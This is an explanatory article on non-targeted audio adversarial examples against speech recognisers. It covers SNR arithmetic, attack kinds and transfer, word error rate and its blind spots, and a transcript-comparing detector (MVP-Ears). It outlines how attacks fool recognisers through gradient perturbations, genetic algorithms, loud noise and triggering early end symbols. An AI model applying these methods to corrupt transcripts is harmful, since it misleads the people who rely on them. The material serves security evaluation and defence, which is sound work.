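# Non-targeted audio adversarial examples made with loud noise, and how word error rate measures them

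## Speech recognition, noise levels and adversarial examples

An automatic speech recognition system, or recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. Noise makes speech harder to understand for both recognisers and people, but a person can sometimes follow a recording that a recogniser gets almost entirely wrong. Security researchers call a recording an adversarial example when somebody has altered it on purpose to get that result. Most researchers compute the alteration with an optimisation algorithm and try to keep it too faint to notice. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) also uses a much cruder method, adding noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 decibels, which makes the noise stronger than the speech. The paper treats the wrongly transcribed recordings as adversarial examples because people could still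 recognise what was said. Whether that label fits depends on how recognisers work, how loud −6 decibels is, and which definition of "adversarial" one uses.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 for each second of speech, and each number (a sample) gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. A recogniser cuts the list into short slices called frames and measures how much energy each frame holds at different frequencies. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and reduces each slice to 80 numbers, one per frequency band. The resulting grid of time against frequency is called a spectrogram. Any noise in the room adds its energy to the same cells as the speech, and every later step receives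 only the sum.

Older recognisers then used a chain of separate parts. According to Zeng and colleagues, an acoustic model matched the frames to phonemes (the smallest units of sound in a language), a dictionary assembled the phonemes into words, and a language model adjusted the words to their context. A single neural network now usually does all of this. Its encoder first converts the spectrogram into a more abstract sequence of vectors. Recognisers differ mainly in how they turn those vectors into text, and this difference matters for noisy speech.

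One method is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, which labels every frame. For each frame the network outputs a probability for every letter, for the space, and for an extra "blank" symbol. A fixed rule turns the labels into text: merge neighbouring repeats, then delete the blanks. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, give an example with ten frames, labelled s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank. These shrink to "see", and the blank in the middle is what keeps the two e's apart. Since many labellings shrink to the same text, the probability of a text C given the audio X is a sum over all the labellings A that lead to it:

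P(C | X) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | h_t)

Here a_t is the label of frame t and h_t is the encoder's output for that frame. The product relies on the strong assumption that the frame labels are independent of each other given the encoder's output. To produce a transcript, the software either takes the most likely label in every frame (greedy decoding) or compares several candidate labellings and keeps the most likely text (beam search).

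The other method adds a decoder, a second network that generates the text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word:

P(C | X) = Π_i P(c_i | c_1, …, c_(i−1), X)

Each new piece of text depends on the whole recording and the text so far. Generation stops when the decoder produces a special end symbol. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) discusses attacks that trigger this symbol too early and so cut the transcript short. Whisper generates text this way, and Radford and colleagues call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model", meaning that it predicts likely text much as a text-only model does, but with the recording as evidence. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) describes some recent recognisers that use a full large language model as the decoder. The transducer is an intermediate design that moves through the frames in order, like CTC, but also uses its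 earlier output.

Both methods are in wide use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a running comparison of recognisers. In March 2026 its open models included 44 with a decoder of either sort, 26 with CTC and 8 transducers, with a few hybrids counted twice. Decoders tend to be more accurate and CTC faster. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) allows an unusually clean comparison because it uses the same kind of speech encoder with each. On five European languages, the largest decoder version had a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) of 4.4%, against 5.8% for the CTC version, which ran about seven times as fast.

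*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when deliberately attacked speech misleads the encoder. CTC errors stayed near the damaged stretch of audio and were mostly wrong or missing words, sometimes words broken into fragments. Whisper's decoder could get stuck in repetition loops or produce fluent text unrelated to what the speaker had said. In one Portuguese example, a sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a subtitling credit followed by thanks for watching, which would give a reader no hint of the error.

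### How loud is −6 decibels?

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log10(P_speech / P_noise)

Power is the average of the squared samples, so it grows with the square of the amplitude. The formula in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), 20 · log10 of the amplitude ratio, therefore gives the same SNR. The SNR falls as the noise gets louder, and loud noise can make it negative.

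Mixing speech and noise at a chosen SNR involves keeping the speech level fixed and turning the noise up or down. Suppose the target SNR is −6 dB, the speech has an average power of 0.0025, and the noise recording has an average power of 0.0004, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1.

1. Find the noise power that gives the chosen SNR, which is P_speech / 10^(SNR/10). For −6 dB the divisor is 10^(−0.6), or about 0.25, so the noise needs a power of about 0.01.
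2. Find the factor that brings the noise recording to that power. It is the square root of the wanted power over the present power: √(0.01 / 0.0004) = 5.
3. Multiply every noise sample by 5 and add the result to the speech, sample by sample.

The noise now has about four times the power of the speech and about twice its amplitude. Other levels that appear in this literature look very different:

| SNR | Noise power relative to speech | Noise amplitude relative to speech |
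|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | about 4 times | about 2 times |
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| 27 dB | about 1/500 | about 1/22 |
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |

The last two rows are typical of adversarial research. Nafez and colleagues kept their attacks at 27 dB or above by capping every sample of the added signal at √(P_speech / 10^(27/10)), the same expression as in step 1 with a square root to turn power into amplitude. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), a study of attacks on Whisper, used 35 and 40 dB. Researchers aim for high values because people are less likely to notice the noise. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) says noise typically becomes hard to perceive at around 20 to 25 dB, which is a rule of thumb and probably a generous one. At 27 dB, Nafez and colleagues estimated that speech remained almost perfectly intelligible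 (0.97 out of 1 on a standard computed score), but they described a steady background hiss that a listener might faintly hear in the pauses between words.

Some attacks use loud noise to compensate for the echoes and distortion that sound picks up between a loudspeaker and a microphone. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) includes examples with a signal-to-noise ratio near −4 dB, and notes that an earlier over-the-air method stayed below 2 dB in every case. Ordinary robustness tests use even lower ratios, and *Whisper-AT* (2023) measured how much worse Whisper became as the ratio fell from 20 dB to −10 dB. Noise at −6 dB is therefore very loud for an adversarial example, though fairly unremarkable for a robustness test.

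SNR figures can be misleading. Some papers instead report "distortion" in decibels, which has the opposite sign. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a mean distortion of −31 dB for its first attack, which means the added signal was far quieter than the speech. That figure compares the loudest sample of each signal, whereas SNR compares average power, so it doesn't convert directly into an SNR of 31 dB. Pauses also lower a recording's average power. If half of a recording is silence, its average power is half that of the speech alone, so noise mixed at an SNR of −6 dB over the whole file gives an SNR of about −3 dB while the person is speaking.

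SNR also doesn't describe what the noise sounds like. White noise has equal power at all frequencies and sounds like a hiss. Speech-shaped noise is just as steady, but it is filtered to match the average frequency spectrum of speech, so more of its energy falls at the frequencies speech uses. Babble is the sound of many people talking at once; Nafez and colleagues used it at a mild 15 dB to test their recognisers against everyday interference. At the same SNR, these noises can degrade recognition by quite different amounts, so a figure like "−6 dB" is incomplete without the type of noise.

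### Kinds of attack

Broadly, an adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still perceives it correctly. Attacks on speech recognisers differ in what the attacker wants and knows.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a text in advance and succeeds only if the recogniser outputs that text. Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, altered a recording of "yes" with "right" as the target. A non-targeted attack, which many papers call untargeted, succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way. Carlini and Wagner give a deliberately trivial example, in which a recogniser writes "test sentense" for "test sentence".

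An attacker adds a signal δ to the original audio x, and the recogniser f transcribes the result. The loss L is a number that grows as the transcription moves away from a given text. A non-targeted attacker looks for a δ that makes L(f(x + δ), correct text) as large as possible, while a targeted attacker looks for one that makes L(f(x + δ), chosen text) as small as possible. The size of δ is normally limited in both cases. A non-targeted attack is stronger when the word error rate against the correct transcript is higher, and a targeted attack is stronger when the word error rate against the chosen sentence is lower, as *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) sets out.

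An attacker with white-box access knows the recogniser's internal parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which show how the loss would change if each sample of the audio moved slightly up or down. A common white-box method moves every sample a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims the change back to the size limit, and repeats. Nafez and colleagues ran 50 such rounds for each recording in their tests. An attacker with black-box access can't see the parameters and has to rely on other methods, such as submitting audio and examining the output. One approach is a genetic algorithm, which adds random changes to a recording, keeps the variants that work best and varies those again. It tends to change the original audio more. Zeng and colleagues cite an average similarity to the original of 94.6% for a black-box method that builds on this idea, against 99.9% for Carlini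 and Wagner's white-box attack. Noise generated or recorded without reference to any recogniser requires neither kind of access.

An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds on a recogniser other than the one it was made for. In 2018, transfer looked rare in audio. Zeng and colleagues tested a recording of "I wish you wouldn't" that an attack had altered so that version 0.1.0 of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open CTC recogniser, transcribed it as "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's services still transcribed it correctly. DeepSpeech 0.1.1, a closely related version, returned "I wish you live". The targeted attack failed on 0.1.1, but the file still counts as a successful non-targeted attack on that version because the transcript was wrong.

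More recent results look worse for defenders, at least among related models. Nafez and colleagues made non-targeted examples with white-box access to public recognisers such as Whisper, then tested them on private versions further trained on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The examples raised the private versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the attack had never queried those versions. A recogniser derived from the same model as the attacked one is easier to fool than an unrelated commercial service, so this doesn't overturn the 2018 finding about Google and Amazon.

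### Does an audible change count?

Definitions of an adversarial example differ in how much a listener may notice. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) has the strictest definition here, requiring the altered audio to sound identical to the original. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes the changes as "(ideally) imperceptible", so inaudibility is a goal but not a requirement. Carlini and Wagner require only that the two recordings be similar according to some metric.

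Published adversarial examples do not always meet the definitions given in the same papers. Samizade and colleagues define the added perturbation as something people cannot detect, then report that a listener to their examples clearly hears "yes" with low noise in the background. Zeng and colleagues depart much further from their opening definition, which requires a "carefully crafted, human-imperceptible perturbation". Noise with four times the power of the speech is plainly perceptible, and simply adding noise is hard to describe as careful crafting. Their noisy recordings qualify only under the broad definition, which depends on whether a person can still make out the words.

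## How word error rate is calculated and what it leaves out

An adversarial example also has to make the recogniser fail, and researchers usually express the size of the failure as a word error rate, or WER. They count the word edits that separate the transcript from the correct text, then divide by the length of the correct text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D counts deletions (missing words) and I counts insertions (extra words). N is the number of words in the reference, which is the correct text. Zeng and colleagues tested several recognisers on a recording of "I wish you wouldn't", for which N is 4.

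| Transcript | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I wish you wouldn't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| I wish you live | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| (empty) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| A sight for sore eyes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 125% |

The last transcript scores above 100% because it has five words, all wrong, while the reference has only four. Each substitution or deletion accounts for one reference word, so together they can't exceed N, but the number of insertions has no limit. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) note in *Too Good to Be True* that WER passes 100% whenever insertions outnumber correct words. A WER of 80% therefore doesn't strictly mean that the recogniser got 80% of the words wrong, although it comes close when there are few insertions.

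### Lining up the words

Before counting errors, the scoring software has to match the words of the transcript to the words of the reference. Matching them by position can overcount errors. If the reference is "I wish you wouldn't" and the recogniser outputs "wish you would not", every word is in the wrong place and all four look like errors. A better alignment deletes "I", keeps "wish" and "you", replaces "wouldn't" with "would" and inserts "not". That makes three edits against four reference words, for a WER of 75%.

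The software looks for the alignment with the fewest edits, a number known as the Levenshtein or edit distance. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turn the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the transcript. Then d(i, 0) = i, d(0, j) = j, and every other value is the smallest of these:

- d(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a reference word
- d(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a transcript word
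- d(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two words differ

Filling in the grid row by row gives the answer in the bottom right corner:

| | (start) | wish | you | would | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| I | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| wish | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| you | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wouldn't | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Tracing the route back from that corner shows which edits the software used. Sometimes two routes have the same number of edits, so they give the same WER but can differ in how many errors of each type they count. For example, turning "I wish" into "wish you" takes either two substitutions or one deletion and one insertion.

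This alignment weights all three kinds of edit equally, which Morris, Maier and Green (2004) showed to be optimal in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*. In simulations, Hunt (1988), in *Evaluating the performance of connected-word speech recognition systems*, found the method generally reliable for accurate recognisers but seriously flawed for poor ones. When few words are correct, the alignment has little to anchor it, so a stray "the" in the transcript can be matched with an unrelated "the" in the reference. Loud noise makes recognisers perform this poorly, so the error counts in such experiments are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

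### Choices that change the figure

Researchers usually normalise both texts first, so that differences in spelling and formatting don't count as errors. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hactar analysed, that the answer is not forty two!", which a recogniser might write as "hactar analyzed that the answer isn't 42." The WER is 67% on the raw text and 56% without capitals and punctuation. It falls to 0% with the normaliser OpenAI published for Whisper, which also standardises contractions, numbers and British and American spelling. In the paper's June 2023 tests of eleven services, full normalisation cut the average WER from 21.83% to 10.16%, mostly by removing capitals and punctuation.

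Normalisation can't correct every difference in how words are written. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed non-adversarial recordings to eleven current dictation systems. Several wrote spoken Urdu in the script used for Hindi, and one wrote it in Latin letters. WER on Urdu was above 85% for several systems, mostly because of the script.

Error rates from several recordings can be combined by averaging them or by pooling, which divides the total errors by the total reference words. Suppose an attack changes the transcript of "I wish you wouldn't" to "A sight for sore eyes", while a second recording of 16 words is still transcribed correctly. Averaging the two error rates gives (125% + 0%) / 2 = 62.5%, and pooling gives 5/20 = 25%. Both figures are correct, but averaging gives a short clip as much influence as a long one. *Latency, Speech Recognition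 and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) pools over all its calls, and Mansoor and colleagues pool over each test set, while de Oliveira and colleagues average over clips.

Transcripts with many repeated words can distort an average WER. De Oliveira and colleagues report word accuracy, which is 1 − WER, and Whisper sometimes repeated itself so much that its accuracy fell as low as −2061%. They therefore set negative accuracies to zero, which is the same as capping WER at 100%. Without the cap, the clip-by-clip correlation between one small Whisper model and human listeners dropped from 0.82 to 0.32. However, the cap gives a long loop of invented words the same score as an empty transcript.

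Calculating WER also requires a reference transcript. When a dataset has none, researchers can use the recogniser's own output on the clean audio instead, which raised word accuracy by roughly 2 points in de Oliveira and colleagues' tests. This may suit an attack study because it isolates what the attack changed, but it also automatically sets the clean WER to zero, however weak the recogniser is. For example, if the recogniser outputs "I wish you would" for the clean recording and the correct "I wish you wouldn't" for the noisy one, the correct transcript gets a WER of 25%.

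Even with a human reference, WER depends on what the reference records. Mansoor and colleagues scored the same transcripts against the script their speaker read from and against the speaker's actual words, including repeats and slips. Gemini's WER on quiet English was 6.9% against the script and 3.7% against the actual words.

### What an attack study has to report

A WER after an attack means little without the WER on the same recordings before it. Here are two recognisers that both reach 80%:

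| | Accurate recogniser | Weak recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| WER on clean audio | 5% | 30% |
| WER after the attack | 80% | 80% |
| Errors added per 1,000 words | 750 | 500 |
| Increase in WER | 16 times | 2.7 times |
| Previously correct words lost | 79% | 71% |

The last row assumes no insertions and that words wrong on the clean audio stay wrong. On that measure the two attacks are fairly close, but the first caused nearly all of the errors in its 80% WER, while the second caused under two thirds. Someone who saw only the 80% would attribute to the second attack 300 errors per 1,000 words that the recogniser already made on the clean audio. High baseline WERs are still common outside well-resourced languages. On Emirati Arabic, the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had WERs between 48.8% and 61.8% at their default settings.

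The study should also give substitutions, deletions and insertions separately. An 80% word error rate could come from deletions, which would leave most of the sentence missing and be obvious to a user, or from substitutions, which could produce a complete, confident-sounding sentence about something else. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a different paper from Mansoor's with the same main title, splits the errors on speech that switches between English and Yoruba. Substitutions made up 69–73% of the errors of every system that stayed faithful to the audio. In the two worst audio language models, 46% and 65% of the errors were insertions, so a large share of their errors were made-up words. The recogniser's design also affects the split under attack.

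Deletions need careful interpretation because the recogniser may never have received the missing words. Many applications first run a voice activity detector, a small program that identifies which parts of the audio contain speech. Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper on whispered English with and without a detector that discarded apparent silence. WER was 10.1% without the detector and 51.4% with it, and missing words accounted for 44.6 percentage points of the higher figure. An attack that affected only the detector would look like a strong attack on Whisper unless the study described every processing step.

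WER is also imprecise when it is measured on only a few clips. In the same study, Zoom's dictation system had a WER of 34.7% on the 16 whispered clips, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 19.2% to 60.2%. When attack papers report a single percentage from a few dozen clips, that figure is probably similarly uncertain.

### Scoring the two kinds of attack

Since a non-targeted attacker wants a high WER against the truth and a targeted attacker a low one against the chosen text, the same transcript can get two very different scores. If the target is "A sight for sore eyes", N is 5 for the second score:

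| Transcript after the attack | WER against the truth | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|
| I wish you wouldn't | 0% | 100% |
| I wish you live | 25% | 100% |
| (empty) | 100% | 100% |
| A sight for sore ice | 125% | 20% |
| A sight for sore eyes | 125% | 0% |

Neither column can replace the other. An empty transcript is a strong result for a non-targeted attacker but a complete failure for a targeted one. "A sight for sore ice" has the same WER against the truth as a transcript that matches the target exactly, but it differs from the target by one word.

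A targeted attack has fully succeeded when WER against the target text is 0%, because the recogniser has then produced exactly the chosen text. There is no equivalent value for a non-targeted attack. The usual definition counts any wrong word as success, but recognisers also make mistakes on clean speech, so this rule would count ordinary errors as successful attacks. Researchers who want a stricter rule have to pick a WER threshold, and the metric itself provides no basis for choosing one.

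WER thresholds vary widely in studies outside security. Mansoor and colleagues call a clip "hard" above 30%, "failed" from 50% and "lost" from 90%, and they chose 50% because a user would then have to retype half of the message. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), which examines how recognition errors affect systems that look up answers to spoken questions, defines "severe garbling" as a WER above 20% with at least one content word changed. A transcript with a WER of 25% could therefore count as severely garbled under this definition but fall below Mansoor and colleagues' threshold for "hard".

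The number of words in the clip also affects what a threshold means. A four-word sentence can only score 0%, 25%, 50% and so on, so a WER above 80% requires at least four errors. For a one-word command such as "yes", any error gives a WER of at least 100%, so a threshold of 80% is no stricter than one of 1%.

### Errors that count the same

WER gives every error the same weight. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, illustrate this with the sentence "I was at home". The transcripts "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" all score 25%, though only "I was home" keeps the meaning. In a police interview, the other two could mislead investigators.

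Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, removed one "not" from each of four 19-word messages, which gives each a WER of 5.26%. In one message, the change makes the speaker worried about a price, but the speaker still books the same ticket. In another, a colleague who will not attend a meeting now will. The researchers also padded a question about reserving seats for a show with fillers, repeated words and a stretched "reaaally". This left the question and the starting time intact but gave a WER of 37.9%, about seven times that of the transcript that reversed whether the colleague would attend the meeting.

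These examples are constructed, but Harrington and colleagues found real ones. They ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young British men and checked the 1,341 errors by hand. About 59% were substitutions, and 88.5% of those lost the original meaning. More worryingly, 26.5% lost the meaning while still making sense and sounding close to what the man had said, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". A reader without the audio is unlikely to catch such an error. The judgements were partly subjective, and the recordings were clear, so the shares may well differ in loud noise.

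Weighting words by type would help only a little. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that replacing "Patrick" with "Patricia" counts the same as replacing it with "playing", which isn't a name. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) finds that correcting nouns, names and verbs improves French transcripts most, and that pronouns matter little. Yet Harrington and colleagues found 17 places where the recogniser swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, such as "both of you" for "both of us", and almost all of these swaps changed the meaning. How much a word matters depends on the sentence and on how the transcript will be used. The Spanish negotiation study therefore reports a separate error rate for sums of money, because mistakes in them can cost the caller.

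Errors on rare but important words have little effect on WER. In Mansoor and colleagues' English set, 183 of the 10,776 words were names. Deepgram's system got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but that gap added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

Noise can cause this kind of damage while barely changing WER. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added recorded noise to 272 simulated doctor-patient consultations, transcribed them with Whisper, and had a language model write the medical notes. Steady background noise raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes that a second model, following a fixed rubric, rated unsafe. In one example, a patient says they don't see a larger circular rash, and the noisy transcript drops the negation. An attacker seeking to cause harm would care much more about that one word than about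 reaching a WER of 80%.

At high error rates, WER doesn't distinguish fluent invention from gibberish. "Thanks for watching everyone" and "Ai wissh yoo wouldn" both score 100% against "I wish you wouldn't". A reader can sound out the second and recover the sentence, but the first gives no sign that it is wrong. Splitting the errors by type doesn't help either, because both transcripts consist of four substitutions. If nobody speaks, N is zero and WER is undefined. OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1 wrote text for all ten of Mansoor and colleagues' speechless clips, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching", so the researchers had to count those cases separately.

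### Alternative measures

Character error rate, CER, applies the same formula to characters:

CER = (S_c + D_c + I_c) / N_c

The subscript means that the counts are of characters, usually including spaces. Without its apostrophe, "I wish you wouldn't" has 18 characters. "Ai wissh yoo wouldn" differs by four edits, so its CER is 22%, while "Thanks for watching everyone" has a CER of over 100%. CER is therefore useful for identifying near misses. On Hindi, Zoom's system had a WER of 34.6% but a CER of 16.3%, from which Mansoor and colleagues concluded that many of its wrong words were only a few characters off. CER is also the natural choice for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. It is no better than WER for detecting a lost "not", which is only three letters long.

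Match error rate and word information lost both deal with the missing upper limit. If H is the number of correct words (hits), then:

MER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

WIL = 1 − H² / ((H + S + D)(H + S + I))

MER is the share of all aligned positions that are errors, so it can't exceed 100%. Lightning AI's *Match Error Rate*, a page of software documentation, writes the denominator as N + I, which is the same number. WIL is 1 minus the word information preserved, which is the product of two fractions. The first, H / (H + S + D), is the share of the spoken words that the recogniser recovered, and the second, H / (H + S + I), is the share of its output that is correct. In *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance*, Morris (2003) derived this product as an approximation to the proportion of information about the spoken words that survives in the transcript, and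 acknowledged that the derivation took many simplifications.

| Transcript | WER | MER | WIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| I wish you live | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| A sight for sore eyes | 125% | 100% | 100% |
| I wish you wouldn't thank you for watching this | 125% | 56% | 56% |

The last two rows have the same WER, although one transcript preserves nothing and the other contains the whole sentence followed by five invented words. MER and WIL give them different scores. The choice of measure hardly matters for accurate recognisers; Kuhn and colleagues measured an average WER of 10.2% and an average MER of 9.9% on the same transcripts. But the choice matters in noise. Morris complained that WER "starts to misbehave" at high error rates, where it gives insertions far more weight than deletions. When he rescored an experiment on spoken digits in subway noise and babble, the recogniser's apparent behaviour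 in the two noises changed completely. Jitsi's *JiWER*, a free scoring package, computes all of these measures from the same alignment.

None of them accounts for meaning. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model to do so by scoring how far a transcript changes the situation the speaker described. Their metric, SITAR, scored the four lost "not"s between 0.68 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the padded question about seats only 0.32. In a test on 30 texts with planted errors, it put 84% of the pairs in the order human labels implied. That figure is probably too high, because Lu and colleagues had dropped five of the original 35 texts to make SITAR's scores for moderate and severe errors as distinct as possible.

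## The 2019 experiment with noise at −6 decibels

The noise experiment is a side test in a paper about detecting targeted attacks. Zeng and colleagues had built a detector, MVP-Ears, that runs several recognisers on the same recording and compares their transcripts. In the first version, from December 2018, they ran no test with noise and only remarked that the detector "should be effective" against non-targeted examples too. The experiment appeared in the longer version for DSN 2019, a conference on dependable computer systems, where it takes up three short paragraphs near the end. Zeng and colleagues considered non-targeted attacks "much weaker" than targeted ones, which may be why they described the experiment so briefly.

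### How MVP-Ears works

The name comes from multiversion programming, a technique from 1977 in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and run them in parallel. Independent teams seldom make the same mistake, so a difference between the results suggests that one program is wrong. Airliner flight-control software uses this method. Speech recognisers also share a specification, turning speech into text, but differ in design, parameters and training data, so an attack on one should fail on the others and the transcripts should differ.

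Zeng and colleagues tested this assumption with CommanderSong, an attack that hides spoken commands in songs and works on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. They followed a published method for making such recordings also work on DeepSpeech by attacking the same audio a second time. The new recordings worked on DeepSpeech but no longer worked on Kaldi. They also chained attacks on two successive versions of DeepSpeech, and none of the resulting recordings worked on both. Changing one setting in Kaldi stopped the original CommanderSong recordings from working.

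MVP-Ears has one target recogniser, which is the one the attacker wants to fool, and at least one auxiliary recogniser. It processes a recording in four steps:

1. All the recognisers transcribe the audio. The target was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, because Carlini and Wagner's published attack works on that version. The auxiliaries were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe.
2. The software converts each transcript into a phonetic code, so that words with the same sound count as the same word. In Soundex, one common scheme, "pear" and "pair" both become P600.
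3. It computes a similarity score between 0 and 1 for the target's code and each auxiliary's code.
4. It flags the recording if the similarity is too low. With one auxiliary, a fixed threshold is enough. With three, each recording has three scores, and a trained classifier decides which combinations look adversarial.

The phonetic step is meant to prevent false alarms. With Google and Amazon as auxiliaries and a simple measure of overlap called the Jaccard index, the detector wrongly flagged 38 of 480 benign recordings. Phonetic codes reduced that to 3. Differences in formatting can still cause false alarms. In the 2018 version, Zeng and colleagues describe one in which DeepSpeech wrote "SEVENTEEN SEVENTEEN" and Google wrote "1717".

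They tried six ways of measuring similarity and chose Jaro-Winkler on the phonetic codes, which gave the best accuracy. For two strings a and b, the standard formula has two parts:

J = (m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m) / 3

JW = J + 0.1 · ℓ · (1 − J)

|a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings, and m is the number of characters that they share at roughly the same positions. t is half the number of shared characters that are out of order. ℓ is the number of identical characters at the very start, up to four, so two strings that begin the same way get a bonus.

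This formula gives surprisingly high scores. If we ignore capitals, the apostrophe and the phonetic step, "I wish you wouldn't" and "I wish you live" have 18 and 15 characters, with 12 matching in order. J is therefore (12/18 + 12/15 + 12/12) / 3 = 0.82, and the bonus for the shared start raises the score to 0.89. "I wish you wouldn't" and "A sight for sore eyes" have no words in common but still score about 0.55, so a sensible threshold must be well above the middle of the scale.

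Because the detector only compares transcripts, it probably fails when the attacker's command closely resembles the original sentence, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "turn on the heating" and "turn off the heating" score 0.97 in the same plain-letter calculation. They argue that the detector still rules out most of the attacker's choices, since earlier attacks could hide any command in any recording.

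*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* still uses the general approach of comparing transcripts, but it takes them from a single recogniser running at several levels of numerical precision.

### Results on targeted attacks

For the main evaluation, Zeng and colleagues used 2,400 benign recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 2,400 targeted adversarial examples, all of which fooled the target recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's white-box method produced 1,800 of the adversarial examples, and a black-box method that could insert at most two words produced the other 600. Each white-box example took 18 minutes to make on average, and each black-box example took 90.

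With all three auxiliaries, the classifier labeled an average of 99.88% of the recordings correctly over five rounds, each training it on four fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. That is about one false alarm and five missed attacks in the whole collection.

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the detector could catch attacks that were absent from its training data. They set a threshold using only the benign recordings, keeping the false positive rate below 5%, and flagged everything that scored lower. The noise experiment later used the same procedure. The results for each auxiliary on its own were:

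| Auxiliary | Accuracy with a trained classifier | Similarity threshold | False positive rate at the threshold | Defence rate at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.88 | 4.13% | 100% |
| Google Cloud Speech | 98.92% | 0.82 | 4.75% | 99.83% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 99.71% | 0.85 | 3.92% | 99.92% |

The defence rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The worst of the three missed 4 of the 2,400 examples. In a related test with two or three auxiliaries, Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier on one attack method and tested it on the other. The defence rate was at least 99.17% in every case.

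DeepSpeech 0.1.1 did surprisingly well given how similar it is to the target. Running it in parallel added only 0.065 seconds to the 8.8 seconds the target took per recording. However, a closely related auxiliary is useful only if attacks don't transfer between related recognisers, and Nafez and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that they now can.

The auxiliary also has to be accurate on ordinary speech. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi as the auxiliary, detection accuracy fell below 80%, on a dataset where guessing would give 50%. They attribute this to Kaldi's poor transcription of the benign recordings. If the auxiliary often gets clean speech wrong, its transcript will differ from the target's even when nobody has attacked the audio.

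Zeng and colleagues also prepared for attacks that might one day fool several recognisers at once. They had no recordings of such attacks, so they simulated the similarity scores. If a targeted attack fools both the target recogniser and Google's, both should output the attacker's command, so their transcripts should match as closely as they would on benign speech. The researchers therefore drew that pair's score from the benign recordings and the remaining scores from real attacks.

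A detector trained only on the real attacks caught between 30% and 65% of simulated attacks that fooled the target and two of the three auxiliaries. After training on simulated attacks of that kind, it classified 97.22% of the test cases correctly, with a false positive rate of 3.47%. A detector trained on one combination of fooled recognisers could still do badly on another, with a defence rate as low as about 10%. These figures depend entirely on the assumption that fooled recognisers output the same text, which is reasonable for a targeted attack but much less so for noise.

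### The test with 118 noisy recordings

For the non-targeted test, Zeng and colleagues took 118 random recordings with a US accent label and a "high-quality vote" from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences that volunteers read into their own microphones. They added noise at an SNR of −6 dB and ran the recognisers on the noisy recordings. They report a word error rate above 80% and write that people could still recognise the speech.

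They then set the similarity threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%, as in the test on unseen attacks. With every auxiliary, the detector flagged more than 90% of the noisy recordings. Zeng and colleagues concluded that adding noise alone can produce non-targeted adversarial examples and that their detector works on these too.

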